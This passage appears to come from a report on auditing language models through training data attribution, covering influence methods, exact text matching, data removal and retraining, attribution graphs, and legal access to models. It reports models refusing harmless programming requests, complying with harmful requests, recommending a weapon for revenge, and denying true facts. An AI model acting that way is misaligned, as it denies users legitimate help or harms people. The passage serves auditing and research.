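| BM25, a standard keyword search | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko, a search by meaning | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Keyword search was much better at finding passages that state the fact, while TrackStar found passages that had more effect on the model. The test of effect favours TrackStar somewhat, because it measures the result of one more training step, which depends on the same gradients that TrackStar compares. Still, the results show that a passage containing the answer doesn't necessarily affect the model most.

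In one example, the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the highest-scoring passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. Chang and colleagues suggest that in cases like this the model may guess from associations between names and nationalities. An auditor who searched for the fact by keyword would not discover that kind of guess, which could be unlawful in a lending model.

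They also examined 1,592 questions that the model got wrong. For 28.5% of them, the top passages included one that supported the model's answer, often because the question had more than one correct answer. For instance, the answer key listed Ricky Gervais as a comedian, while the model called him an actor. Attribution can therefore expose faults in an auditor's test as well as in the model.

TRAK, one of the methods described earlier, did well at finding the right sentence among about 300 candidates. With 19.6 million candidates, it almost never ranked a correct sentence near the top. So good results on a small test are weak evidence that a method will work on a full training set.

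### Exact text matching

A simpler approach is to look for training documents that contain the model's exact words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes all their training data. The largest model's training data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

The search is fast because the developers sort every possible starting point in the training text in advance, alphabetically by the text that follows it. To find the longest match for a phrase, the program looks up where the phrase would fall in that order and checks the entries on either side. It repeats this from every position in the answer and discards any match that lies inside a longer one. It then keeps the matches with the most unusual wording and retrieves up to ten documents for each. Processing an answer of about 450 tokens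 takes 4.5 seconds on a machine with no graphics processors.

*OLMoTrace* requires the training data but not the model's weights. An auditor could use it to check whether a model has repeated someone's private records or a copyrighted text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) illustrates OLMoTrace with a model-written biography of Celine Dion, much of which matches training documents in long phrases. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the answer, or even as evidence that the answer is true.

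Small changes in wording can also make an exact search fail. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested exact search on code with renamed variables. For passages longer than 15 tokens, it ranked the true source first much less often than a method that compares overall patterns.

Auditors also learn little about decisions from matches. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced an OLMo model's moral judgments and found that 86% of the copied tokens were in its reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision itself. Some of that difference is unavoidable because decisions are short. Matching a word like "refuse" would also be useless because it appears in so many documents.

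### Do influential texts have the relevant property?

Most studies of language models don't check whether the model learned the behaviour from the kind of text under suspicion. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked this by training pairs of models. They trained the first model on the full data and the second after removing every sentence they could find with a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or a particular fact. They then kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong. For those questions, a good attribution method should rank the removed sentences highly.

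The methods worked on average but were unreliable for individual questions. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring texts had the right property. For words such as "himself" and "herself", only 30% did, although a keyword search reached 100%. For facts, the methods reached at most 35%.

Some of the other texts were indirectly relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". In one experiment on facts, 66% of the top texts mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, such as Paris without France. Fragments with no main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22% of the top texts, a systematic error that averaging can't remove. Sindlinger and colleagues think this happened because scaling every gradient to the same length gives too much weight to a name in a very short text.

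Their models were small, with at most 5.6 billion tokens of training data, and they trained each one only once. Even so, the project took 1,730 hours of graphics processor time, including failed runs. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) reports a related check with 270 models of 67 million parameters, each trained with different groups of sentences removed. It warns that influence functions may miss groups of sentences that are redundant, as the applicant's two adverse marks were.

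### From single answers to behaviours

An auditor usually wants to explain a tendency, such as giving harmful advice, which no single answer fully represents. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, start instead from a direction $v$ in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the tendency. If $a(x)$ is the activity at one layer when the model reads a prompt $x$, the strength of the tendency is $v \cdot a(x)$. They put the gradient of this quantity into the influence formula in place of the gradient of an answer's loss:

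$$\text{influence of } z = \nabla_\theta\bigl(v \cdot a(x)\bigr)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z).$$

When a model recommended a weapon for taking revenge, ordinary influence functions traced the answer to groups of training texts about legal terms, tax relief and food, because the answer happened to use some legal language. Concept Influence traced it to groups about crime, conspiracy theories and oppression.

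Researchers tested the rankings on four datasets in which half the examples were harmful, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained a model with about 7 billion parameters, and had another language model rate how "evil" its answers were. The removal lowered the rating substantially, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could make the model much worse than training on the full set.

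They also tried a shortcut that skips the Hessian and all the gradients and measures how strongly each training example activates the direction $v$. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, while Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, not counting the time to prepare the Hessian. The shortcut sometimes failed when the harmful examples looked very different from the behaviour they caused, as when training on wrong answers to maths problems made a model malicious.

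On a real collection of conversations, however, the shortcut did best. Training on all the conversations raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its harmfulness rating from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the shortcut rated safest produced the same score of 67, with a harmfulness rating of 0.8. An auditor with a small budget could reasonably try the shortcut first.

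### Removing the data and retraining

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of a full audit. It examines Tülu 3, a model whose post-training data is published. The model sometimes denied true facts. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, for example, it replied that he hadn't.

They built a tool that traces such failures without gradients. A language model first writes short descriptions of every training prompt and response, such as "uses formal vocabulary" or "provides code". For a bad answer, the tool finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training responses and counts the kinds of prompt that produced those responses. This method explained, for example, why Tülu 3 often wrote code when people used elaborate language. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those uses came from one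 collection of coding exercises.

The false denials came from a collection of about 11,000 prompts used to train the model to challenge mistaken users. About 250 were questions about inventions that never happened, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the correct response was a denial. The model had apparently learned to deny the premise of any question in that form.

Murray and colleagues then trained new models with different numbers of these examples, and the models trained with fewer of them denied fewer true facts. Adding examples that confirmed real inventions also helped, so a developer doesn't have to delete anything. In every case, the models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. The retraining left out the later reinforcement learning stage, which could strengthen or weaken the effect.

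The interpretability company Goodfire reports a similar success with a safety problem. During *preference training*, which shows a model a better and a worse answer to each request, OLMo 2 7B began to comply with some harmful requests that it had refused before. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, researchers found the responsible examples, removed them and retrained the model, which significantly reduced the behaviour. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* describes the same kind of side effect in a newer set of about 260,000 answer pairs. According to Ai2, which published the pairs, the analysis also exposed changes that nobody would have thought to test for, such as the model complying more often with requests for fan fiction in which a character passes gas in a pond and kills the fish.

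But removal often fails. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried several attribution methods on a range of behaviors that an OLMo model had learned in post-training, including using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal and telling people that their feelings are valid. They removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained a version of the model that needs less compute. Most of the behaviors changed very little, though refusing requests was an exception.

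The false denials came from a few hundred examples with a distinctive form, while examples of a habit like using bold type probably appear throughout the training data. If thousands of examples teach the habit, removing the few hundred with the highest attribution scores leaves most of them in place, so the removal could fail even if the scores were correct. An auditor can't tell from a failed removal whether the method picked the wrong examples or too few of them.

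None of these experiments involved lending, but an auditor could use the same procedure on a lender's language model that seemed to refuse anyone with a debt in collection:

1. Write pairs of files that differ only in whether they mention such a debt, and measure the difference in refusal rates.
2. Rank the post-training examples by their influence on that difference.
3. Retrain the model without the top-ranked examples, and separately without the same number of randomly chosen ones.
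4. Compare the refusal rates of the two new models on fresh files, and check that their other decisions haven't become worse.

The random removal is important because retraining alone can change some decisions. If both new models refuse fewer people with debts in collection, the change may be unrelated to the ranking.

### Tracing a decision inside the model

An *attribution graph* shows how the words in a prompt lead, through internal concepts, to the model's answer. To draw one, researchers build a substitute model whose internal units mostly correspond to recognisable concepts. They run the prompt through it, calculate how much each active unit contributes to the others and to the answer, and remove the weak connections.

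In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". To check this path, they replaced the activity for Texas with that for California inside the original model, which then answered "Sacramento". An auditor could similarly test whether an applicant's name leads to a refusal through a concept such as nationality.

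The graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and even those graphs showed only part of the process. That figure comes from an early version of the method and a model that is now old. A low success rate matters less to an auditor than to an applicant, because the auditor can choose other cases. But simple decisions may be easier to trace, so the cases that work may not be typical.

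An attribution graph doesn't show which training data created its connections. The exact sum over training steps that Eichin and colleagues use, described earlier, can also divide each contribution among the model's parameters. They have applied this to a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Storing every score would require a number for each combination of training step, parameter, training example and output, so they add up the scores over large groups or use only some of the steps.

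### How much access an auditor needs

| Access | What an auditor can do | What she still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Change files and compare results; search for unwanted behaviour | Find the training examples behind it |
| Answers and training data | Match exact text; rank examples with a stand-in model | Confirm that the ranking holds for the real model |
| Weights only | Draw attribution graphs; measure internal concepts | Find the training examples behind them |
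| Weights and training data | Use influence functions, TrackStar or Concept Influence | Confirm the effect of removing examples |
| All of these, plus the training code and enough computing power | Remove examples and retrain | Retrain the largest models from scratch at a reasonable cost |

Auditors can find many problems from a model's answers alone. Murray and colleagues wrote a program that repeatedly generates prompts, scores the answers for a given fault and combines the characteristics of the prompts that worked best. They used it on commercial models without access to the models' internals. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, refused a harmless programming request that contained words such as "invoice" and "voucher". The faults usually persisted when the researchers reworded the prompts. Because the program searches for failures, its results don't show how often ordinary users would encounter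 them.

An auditor who has the training data but not the model can train a stand-in. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, using the linear datamodeling score described earlier. For GPT-2, a small, old language model, attribution with a stand-in of the same design scored 0.169. A stand-in with two-thirds of the parameters scored 0.165, and one with 3% of the parameters scored 0.104. Training the stand-in to imitate the original's answers made almost no difference.

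Zhang and colleagues conclude that the stand-in needs the same general design as the original, but their results for images suggest that even this may not be enough. For an image model called ResNet-9, an identical stand-in scored 0.32, while ResNet-18, a larger model from the same family, scored 0.10. Companies often keep a commercial model's design secret, so an auditor would have to partly guess which design to use.

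In the same study, a GPT-2 model that had never seen the dataset produced slightly better scores (0.18) than the model trained on it (0.16). Such scores may reflect how useful the data are in general, but they are poor evidence of why a particular model refused a particular person.

Disclosure laws give auditors much less than these methods require. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets. A summary may show that a model was trained on a certain website, but auditors can't use it to calculate an influence score or search the training data for a phrase.

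Regulators can get more access. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from the provider of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model. For the evaluation, it can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts. For high-risk systems, Article 74 gives national authorities full access to the training data where they need it for their tasks, but the EU has postponed the high-risk requirements for credit scoring. A lender that builds its system on another company's language model may also have no pretraining data to hand over.

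Neither these articles nor the disclosure laws give researchers, journalists or refused applicants a right to the weights or the training data. They don't mention retraining either, so an auditor who wanted to check a finding by retraining the model would probably need the developer to do it. That is most realistic for post-training, where the datasets are small enough for a developer to repeat the work. For most commercial models, outsiders can't run the kind of audit that Murray and colleagues carried out on Tülu 3, because the developers don't publish their training examples.
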